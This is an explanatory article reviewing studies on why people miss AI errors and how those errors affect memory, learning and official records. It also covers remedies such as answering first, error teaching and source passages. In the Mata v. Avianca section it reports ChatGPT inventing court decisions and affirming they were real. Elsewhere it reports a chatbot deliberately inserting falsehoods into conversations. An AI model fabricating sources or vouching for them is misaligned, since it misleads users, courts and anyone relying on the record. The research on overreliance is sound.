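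Expertise makes checking easier, but explanations didn't help clinicians in a study of skin disease published in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that nearly 800 people took part, from laypeople to primary care doctors, and that the AI's explanations were much less persuasive to those with more clinical training, but still had some effect. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

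Links help because they give readers evidence from outside the explanation. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, so its answer was wrong. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources, found the mistake and corrected it.

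However, most participants in the main experiment (189 of 308) never opened a link, and participants opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link still got only 37.0% of answers right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may exist because those who did were more careful or doubtful to begin with.

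The links in this experiment were also better than many of those in real AI answers. The researchers found that they were all genuine and relevant, and tended to be accurate, whereas the audits of Google's AI Overviews found many statements that the linked pages didn't support. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources. Poor links could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing without helping readers find the error.

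### When the flaw shows in the text

Readers can spot some mistakes without outside evidence because the explanation contradicts the answer. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction of this kind. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Without an explanation they agreed about 73% of the time, so the contradictory explanations didn't make the wrong answers more persuasive, but they lowered agreement only slightly. The researchers found these contradictions in the AI's text rather than assigning them at random, so the three questions may have differed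 from the other nine in some other way, such as how easy they were to guess.

The more surprising figure is the 69.7%. A reader needed only to compare two numbers in one paragraph, and most still accepted the answer.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found something similar among 24 professionals. Each judged 15 GPT-5 responses to questions from a critical thinking test. In seven of the responses, the researchers had left the reasoning intact but changed the conclusion to one that was wrong and didn't follow from it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often people judged the responses correctly.

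| Length of response | Caught a wrong response (95% confidence interval) | Accepted a right response |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length responses give readers enough reasoning without overwhelming them, but the evidence is thin. All the responses were fairly short, from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three length groups after GPT-5 had written them. If the seven wrong responses were evenly split, each group had only two or three, so the medium ones may just have contained more obvious contradictions. The intervals also overlap. The safer finding is that people often missed an error even when the reasoning above it supported the opposite conclusion.

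Most real errors are harder to see than these, because a model's later reasoning is usually consistent with its early mistake. Vague writing can also hide a flaw, because it makes few claims a reader could test. HospiMedica reports that people in the skin study often found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

Reasoning traces may sometimes reveal problems that a polished explanation would hide. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study called the full trace unhelpful in 43.5% of cases. In those cases, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. So a confusing trace may be a useful warning, even though traces don't reliably show how a model reached its answer. Harder problems could also have produced both the confusing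 traces and the wrong answers.

### When errors are rare

In almost all these experiments, the AI got between a quarter and half of the questions wrong. People who use a good model for everyday questions encounter errors far less often, so doubting any given answer is less likely to catch one.

Suppose a reader has a vague feeling that something is off about 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The probability that an answer is wrong, given this feeling, is

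0.6 × error rate ÷ (0.6 × error rate + 0.1 × (1 − error rate))

A contradiction in the text is a stronger sign that an answer is wrong. Suppose it appears in 25% of wrong answers, as it did for Theta, and in 0.5% of right ones.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Probability of an error, given a vague doubt | Probability of an error, given a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 98% |
| 10% | 40% | 85% |
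| 2% | 11% | 51% |

When a model is wrong 2% of the time, about nine in ten of a reader's vague doubts are false alarms. A reader who learns this from experience will reasonably stop acting on such doubts, and will then miss errors that they would have caught by acting on the same doubts with a worse model. Contradictions, however, are worth investigating at every error rate in the table.

Some evidence suggests that people rely less on an AI tool after seeing it make more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

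The bids differed by only six cents, although a 90% chance of 50 cents is worth 20 cents more than a 50% chance (45 cents versus 25). People had to write the instructions for the tool, so they may also have doubted how well they wrote them. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people would notice its mistakes. It also gave people the tool's failure rate, which chatbot users seldom know.

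Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied vigilance more directly in a field experiment with recruiters. The HBS AI Institute quotes Dell'Acqua's warning that workers whose AI seems too good may end up "mindlessly following its recommendations without deliberation". Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* gives examples that don't involve LLMs, including military operators who accepted automated threat classifications despite contrary evidence and drivers who followed early satellite navigation into lakes. These cases show that such lapses happen, but they don't show how quickly attention falls as errors become rarer.

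The rarity of errors also affects whether persuasive explanations help readers. Suppose an explanation had the same average effect as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the AI was right 95% of the time. In a thousand answers, people would accept more than 80 additional right answers and about three additional wrong ones. Their accuracy would improve considerably, even though each error would be harder to catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends, like the value of checking, on how much harm a missed error causes.

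## What unnoticed errors do to memory, learning and later work

The harm from a missed error depends on what happens to it next. People may remember it as something they saw, learn a faulty method from it, or put their name on a document that contains it and that others rely on.

### Remembering the summary instead of the event

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied summaries of an event that people had watched. They used two short animated clips of a red car that turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips are almost identical, but one has a stop sign at the junction and the other has a yield sign.

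According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers first had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral and to write at least 300 words. Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average they left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of the summaries added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

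Two clips and one prompt are too few to show how often models fail at this in general, and Flash-Lite was a small model that Google had released more than a year earlier.

In the memory experiment, people watched one of the clips, then came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary and answer 12 two-option questions. The key question was which sign the car had approached. Of the 328 adults in the final sample, those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those whose summary named the wrong sign.

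Participants still remembered the clip as a whole, since 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct. The researchers told some people that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that this made no difference, and neither did people's trust in AI or familiarity with it.

The gap of 39 percentage points isn't all damage, because an accurate summary also tells readers the right answer. A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose a share s of people choose whichever sign the summary names, and the rest answer from memory and are right with probability m. Then

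accuracy after an accurate summary = s + (1 − s) × m = 0.836

accuracy after a misleading summary = (1 − s) × m = 0.448

Subtracting the second line from the first gives s = 0.388, so m = 0.448 ÷ 0.612, or about 0.73. On these assumptions, about four in ten people relied on the text, and without any summary, people would have been right about 73% of the time. The accurate text therefore raised that figure by about 10 percentage points, and the misleading text lowered it by about 28.

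People can repeat an error from a text without having a false memory. Some may never have noticed the sign and filled the gap from the summary. Others may have remembered it but trusted the written account more. All of them would have given an investigator the same wrong answer.

The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written ones, so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a summary changes a detail. The models' most serious fault was leaving out a collision, and the experiment doesn't show that such an omission makes people forget the collision.

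Psychologists knew long before LLMs existed that information received after an event can distort people's memory of it. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car accident and gave some of them false information about a stop or yield sign. The false information distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it straight after the slides. Sim and colleagues' participants also read the summary just before their test, so that experiment may show the effect near its strongest.

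### Witnesses as checkers

Some American police forces already ask officers to check AI-written accounts of events the officers witnessed. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes systems that draft a report of what an officer did and saw, sometimes directly from a body-camera recording. The officer must then review the draft.

This safeguard works only if reading the draft doesn't change the officer's memory. In the collision study, 55% of the people who read about the wrong sign later chose it. An officer misled in the same way would have approved the report and sincerely believed it.

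A memory that matches a draft is good evidence for the draft only if the draft hasn't shaped the memory. A witness who has just read the draft therefore gives it little support, much as a chart gives little support to a claim drawn from the same faulty data. The recording is still independent evidence, as are any notes the officer made before reading the draft.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired people's memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

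Spearing and colleagues also had some people search for errors or watch body-camera footage. They call these safeguards "largely effective" in the article, but describe the protection as partial in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). The participants had only read about the incident, but an officer who was there may have a stronger memory to compare with the report.

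*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an American experiment in which a chatbot deliberately included small falsehoods in its conversations. People who talked to it had more false memories and remembered less of the correct information.

### When AI summaries improve recall

People readily absorb what they read, which is useful when the text is right. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o summaries with human-written texts about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of student protests that began in 1968, two events that most Americans know little about.

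In the first experiment, 193 people read about the strike in either an AI summary or a text adapted from a blog post by experts. In the second, about 1,900 people read about both events in either AI summaries or shortened Wikipedia articles. In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly, by 0.48 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the typical reader of an AI summary did better than about 68% of those who read the human text.

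Telling people that an AI had written the summary didn't reduce the benefit, and giving the summary a liberal or conservative slant didn't either, as long as it contained the same facts. The AI summaries tended to have shorter sentences and be more readable than the Wikipedia texts. This may explain the result, but Karell and colleagues tested too few texts to be sure.

The conditions favoured the AI, particularly in the first experiment, where the researchers gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to include the information. For the second, they chose questions that people could answer from any version of the text. People took the tests immediately, so the experiments didn't measure how much they remembered later.

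These results are consistent with the collision study. Karell and colleagues made sure their summaries contained the facts they would ask about, while Sim and colleagues deliberately used some summaries that were wrong. In both studies, people took in what they read, whoever they thought had written it. If clear writing helps people remember a correct date, it will probably help them remember a wrong one too.

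Reading one clear summary may also teach less than searching for information. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening and scams. Those who used AI digests learned faster than those who searched the web, but they remembered fewer concrete facts, and the advice they wrote afterwards was shorter and more like one another's. Karell and colleagues gave all their participants a finished text, so none of them had to find and compare sources.

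### The illusion of understanding

A person can remember an explanation and feel that they understand the subject even when the explanation is wrong. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) defines an illusion of understanding as believing both that an explanation is correct and that one has understood the topic, when at least one of those beliefs is false.

For example, a student can follow the multiplication in the faulty explanation that gave the height of a 20-metre bridge as 40 metres, and feel ready for the next problem without understanding how far things fall. The paper cites earlier research in which people who saw common misconceptions presented as scientific explanations also felt they had understood the subject well.

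Correct explanations can create a false sense of progress too. In an online experiment reported in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners who made mistakes saw either just the correct answer or the answer with an explanation. They rated the explanations as more effective, but the explanations didn't reliably improve learning. Adding an LLM-personalised explanation made no detectable difference either. All the learners knew little about the subject at the start, and the researchers suggest that novices may not be equipped to understand detailed explanations.

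A model's rating of an explanation can be just as misleading. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations that LLM judges rated highly gave people no advantage over learning by themselves. Short explanations by experts did help people who started with better scores. These results come from exploratory subgroup comparisons, so they need confirmation.

### Learning from a chatbot that makes mistakes

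In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants also had an online textbook and could search the web. They could report a problem using a button under every reply, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

Learners whose chatbot made errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting one, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none.

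The researchers call the study quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some of the gap may also come from people who copied a wrong answer during practice without learning a wrong rule. But the gap was large, and it was larger for people who knew less about statistics.

This is partly because some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. Beginners know too little to notice many such conflicts, so this approach works worst for them, even though they most need to check.

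Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues got a very different result in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025). They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked on 12 maths problems. One group got no feedback, and the others got LLM-written feedback that contained errors every time, half the time or never.

| Feedback | Significant improvement from first test to second? | Significantly more improvement than with no feedback? |
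|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong half the time | No | No |
| Always wrong | Yes | Yes |

People who got only faulty feedback spent longer on the problems and were more confused than those who got none. Steinbach and colleagues think these people still learned because they noticed the mistakes and worked harder to make sense of the feedback. The time and confusion measures fit this explanation but don't prove it. The tests before and after the feedback used the same questions, so the improvement may not carry over to new problems.

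Feedback with errors half the time helped less than feedback with errors every time, which seems odd. With about 63 people per group, the difference could be due to chance. Possibly, constant errors made people suspicious, while a mix of right and wrong feedback gave them less reason to doubt any one message. Li and colleagues' learners also faced occasional errors, in a subject that was new to many of them. People are more likely to learn from errors when they can recognize them.

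Real tutoring systems can be much more accurate than these. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised messages that Google's LearnLM drafted for students. The tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or about 0.1%. In one, the model asked a student about their claim that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. The count leaves out any errors the tutors missed.

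### When people lose access to the AI

People who let a model do their work get less practice, which can make later errors harder for them to catch even if everything the model writes is correct. The best-known evidence is a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand school students in Turkey. Students who had practised maths with a chatbot scored 17% worse in a later exam without it than students who had never had one (reported in Robinson, 2026, *They looked like they were learning. Then the AI was taken away*).

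The chatbot users had done better during practice. In the same trial, a tutor that guided students instead of giving unrestricted help largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect within about a quarter of an hour. In the first experiment, American adults worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and get the right one. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

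The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by asking it for answers. The final sample left out 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 who had the AI, so more weak performers remained in the AI group.

A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to six percentage points, with 71% solved after using the AI and 77% without it. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems was not.

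| How people used the AI in the second experiment | People | Solved without it | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| AI not available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the table doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe. In the table, those who ignored the AI did better than those who never had it, presumably because confident solvers were more likely to ignore it. The groups had similar scores on the easy problems beforehand, but those problems may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

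*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation, because participants chose whether to ask for AI help with logic puzzles. Those who had asked later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute by themselves, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises a small randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin of 52 software developers. Those who used AI while learning scored 17% lower than the others on a later test without AI, and they did not finish the learning task significantly faster.

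Other studies found no loss. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it, with or without a GPT-4.1 assistant. The assistant greatly improved the work. Everyone then had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

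This follow-up came straight after the task and concerned the same business problem. It shows that people had taken in some of what the assistant helped them write, but not that they could diagnose a new problem, and Cruces and colleagues don't present it as a general test of skill. They also found that heavy users of the assistant did much better in the follow-up only if they had put sustained effort into the task themselves.

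In a study described by the MIT Media Lab, a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it. But their accuracy before they got help didn't detectably improve from session to session. Their unassisted accuracy on new items right after using the chatbot fell over the weeks of the study. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that also found an immediate benefit, but no later gain or loss in skill.

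Most of these experiments tested skills that people were still practising, so they show that people learned less, not that experts forgot what they knew. The evidence on established skills is weaker. In several clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is worrying, but other things may have changed over the same period, such as the patients or the doctors' workload.

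No one knows whether any of this is happening across whole populations. Aysa Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that current data can't show whether it is, because companies record what people do with AI but not what they can do without it.

Researchers also have not yet shown that lost practice makes people worse at catching a model's mistakes. The connection is plausible because people who know more about a subject tend to notice more errors in it, but the experiments measured how well people solved problems or remembered material. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that none of the studies it reviews is a substitute for a delayed test of whether people can verify an AI's work.

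### How an error enters the record

An error can also affect people who never used the model. It usually reaches them in four steps:

1. Output: a model writes something false.
2. Sign-off: a person approves it.
3. Record: an institution files or publishes it.
4. Reuse: someone else relies on the record.

The first user knows that a model wrote the text, but later readers may see only a lawyer's signature or a consultancy's logo and assume that somebody has checked it. If three people each had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, all three would miss it one time in eight, compared with half the time if the second and third relied on the first person's check.

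In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, lawyers opposing a motion to dismiss an injury claim against an airline cited at least six nonexistent court decisions in a filing. ChatGPT had invented the citations, and a lawyer had asked it to confirm that they were real. One lawyer had done the research, and a colleague signed the filing without checking the cases.

When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the two lawyers at first defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for defending the citations after they were challenged, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

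Errors in a report for the Australian government got as far as publication. In 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book whose title was outside her field. The book didn't exist, and neither did some academic papers the review cited. The review also included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

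Deloitte corrected the review, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. It didn't publicly blame the model for the errors. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. But Rudge pointed out that the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggests that the original claims hadn't come from any particular source.

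| Step | Who could have caught the error in *Mata v. Avianca* | Who could have caught it in Deloitte's review |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The lawyer who used ChatGPT, by looking up the cases in a legal database | The staff who drafted the text, by opening the references |
| Sign-off | The colleague who signed the filing | Whoever approved the review at Deloitte |
| Record | The airline's lawyers and the judge, who did catch it | The department, before it published the review |
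| Reuse | Anyone citing a ruling based on the fake cases, had there been one | Officials and researchers who used the review, including Rudge, who did catch it |

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes in a filing, which is probably why the fake cases never became the basis of a ruling. Nobody has that role when a department receives a report it has paid for. The invented quotation was potentially more serious than the missing books and papers, because it misstated the law to a government that might act on it.

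Errors in AI-assisted legal briefs cause harm beyond fines and refunds. The airline's lawyers had to search for decisions that didn't exist. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Linda Kevins, a New York judge, who warned in January 2026 that such filings waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on false opinions.

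### Counting the errors that people find

The most widely cited count of these cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. Charlotin also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and describes including them as a judgement call. People can suggest additions.

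The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. That is an increase of 729 in 146 days, or about five a day. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found, so courts may not be finding new cases at that rate.

The figures include only errors that somebody found. Willison (2025) notes that the database covers lawyers who were caught, not everyone who used AI. For a case to appear in it, someone has to notice the error, a court has to discuss it in a decision, and the decision has to reach Charlotin. Roughly,

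recorded cases = filings with invented material × share that reach the database

The number of cases in the database can rise even as fewer filings contain invented material. Suppose 10,000 filings contain invented material and 20% of them reach the database, which gives 2,000 cases. If the number of such filings then halved but the share reaching the database rose to 50%, there would be 2,500 cases. The count could also fall while such filings became more common, if courts grew so used to fake citations that they stopped writing about them.

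The count is also skewed towards errors that are easy to prove. A search reveals an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the claim. Tools that draw on real legal documents don't remove this risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

Deloitte's errors likewise came to light because Rudge knew Crawford's work well enough to find the book's title implausible. If the review had credited the book to someone Rudge had never heard of, the reference might not have seemed suspicious.

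## Methods for getting errors checked

Remedies for missed errors are meant to make catches like Rudge's depend less on luck. Some make readers put in more effort, some make checking easier, and some have software do the checking.

An invoice shows how they differ. Suppose Hartley Paper bills a firm for 25 boxes at 13.75 each. The invoice gives a net amount of 343.75, tax of 68.75 and a total of 412.50. A note on the second page deducts a credit of 50.00 for damaged boxes. A model turns the invoice into a record with four errors:

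| Field | Record | Invoice | What could stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount due | 412.50 | 362.50 | A clerk works out the amount before seeing the record |
| Invoice date | 12 June | 2 June (12 June is the delivery date) | The clerk sees the relevant line of the invoice beside the field |
| Quantity | 52 | 25 | Software multiplies quantity by price |
| Payment period | 30 days | None given | The model can leave the field empty |

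All four values have the right type, so the record passes a schema check.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick decisions to make people think. Doctors used them long before LLMs, for example as checklists or pauses before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing designs for AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

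| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but on meals where the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged. Putting these figures into the accuracy formula, with the AI right 75% of the time, gives an agreement rate of about 72% without forcing and 67% with it. People apparently also rejected more good advice, which offset the benefit of catching more errors.

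The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. People found the forcing designs more complex and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably drop those designs.

The benefit also depended on people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people with high and low scores about equally to find the right ingredient. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, people with high scores improved from 2% to 11%, while those with low scores went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric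 patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

A clerk who had to enter the amount due before seeing the record would need to read the whole invoice. If they noticed the credit, they would enter 362.50 and see that the record showed a different amount. They wouldn't necessarily catch the wrong date, because they didn't have to enter it. Asking for every field would catch more errors, but the clerk would then be repeating the model's work by hand.

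### Forcing with language models

Later tests with LLMs have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

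People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest faults, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but not from the control group. The questions didn't significantly increase people's reported mental load. People thought the what-if question was more helpful, although those who answered it missed more faults.

Another analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict this. It shows the assumptions group with less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. But it also shows people doing better on the faulty plans, while the unadjusted figures show them doing worse. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If so, the assumptions group did do better than the control group. Someone would have to rerun the analysis to check.

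Forcing also takes time that people may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read documents of varying trustworthiness and write an essay justifying a decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use an LLM in the first third of that time, the last third, throughout or not at all.

With 30 minutes, people who started without the LLM wrote better essays than those who had it from the start, and they remembered more of the documents. With 10 minutes, those who had the LLM from the start wrote the better essays. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so these ratings would have been a poor guide to which arrangement worked. The study measured essay quality, not how many of the LLM's errors people caught, but it suggests that a clerk with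 a minute per invoice may gain nothing from having to answer before seeing the LLM's answer.

Having people answer before they see the AI's opinion also matters less when the AI is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82% after reading the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

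The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. Because the researchers didn't plant any errors, the trial can't show which order would have helped doctors catch a bad recommendation.

### Teaching people where models fail

Forcing requires people to be careful with every answer. If they knew where a model tends to fail, they could check only its answers in those areas. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people may struggle to identify these areas, because a model's success in one field doesn't reliably predict how it will do in another.

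Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, first asked whether models have failure patterns worth teaching. They measured each group of questions in two ways:

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

A pattern is worth teaching if the model often fails on it and it accounts for a large share of the model's errors. The researchers looked for groups of questions where the model gets at least one in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). In a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned to avoid that type of problem would still get no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors.

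The researchers then tested teaching on 20 people. Participants saw 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use the AI for each. They studied descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail, but the gains were uneven:

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
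|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. The study had no untaught group for comparison, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

Better predictions may not lead to better answers. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same patterns and found no improvement in the accuracy of the answers people gave with the LLM's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person can know the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. Their own study didn't measure the accuracy of people's final answers.

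General training in AI doesn't fully protect people from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm from the errors.

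### Making a check cheaper

People check more when checking is easy, as the maze experiments showed. Finding the relevant part of the source for them is one way to make it easier. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this with two alternatives. They had 162 people judge answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened species. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong.

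One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the last group read an LLM's explanation of whether the answer was right. Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and how often each group accepted answers. From these it is possible to estimate W, the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

acceptance = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × W

accuracy = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × (1 − W)

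Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

W = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Right answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| LLM's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the kinds of mistakes they made differed greatly. People who read the LLM's explanation accepted nearly every answer, though 30% were wrong, and let through more than twice as many errors as people with the full article. People given the passages instead of the full article took over a quarter less time and let through no more errors, but they rejected more right answers.

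The experiment put the LLM's explanations at an unfair disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but the same model had produced both the answers and the explanations. They also instructed the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. The experiment shows the danger of an automatic justification that looks like a check. A model with neutral instructions might have caught more errors.

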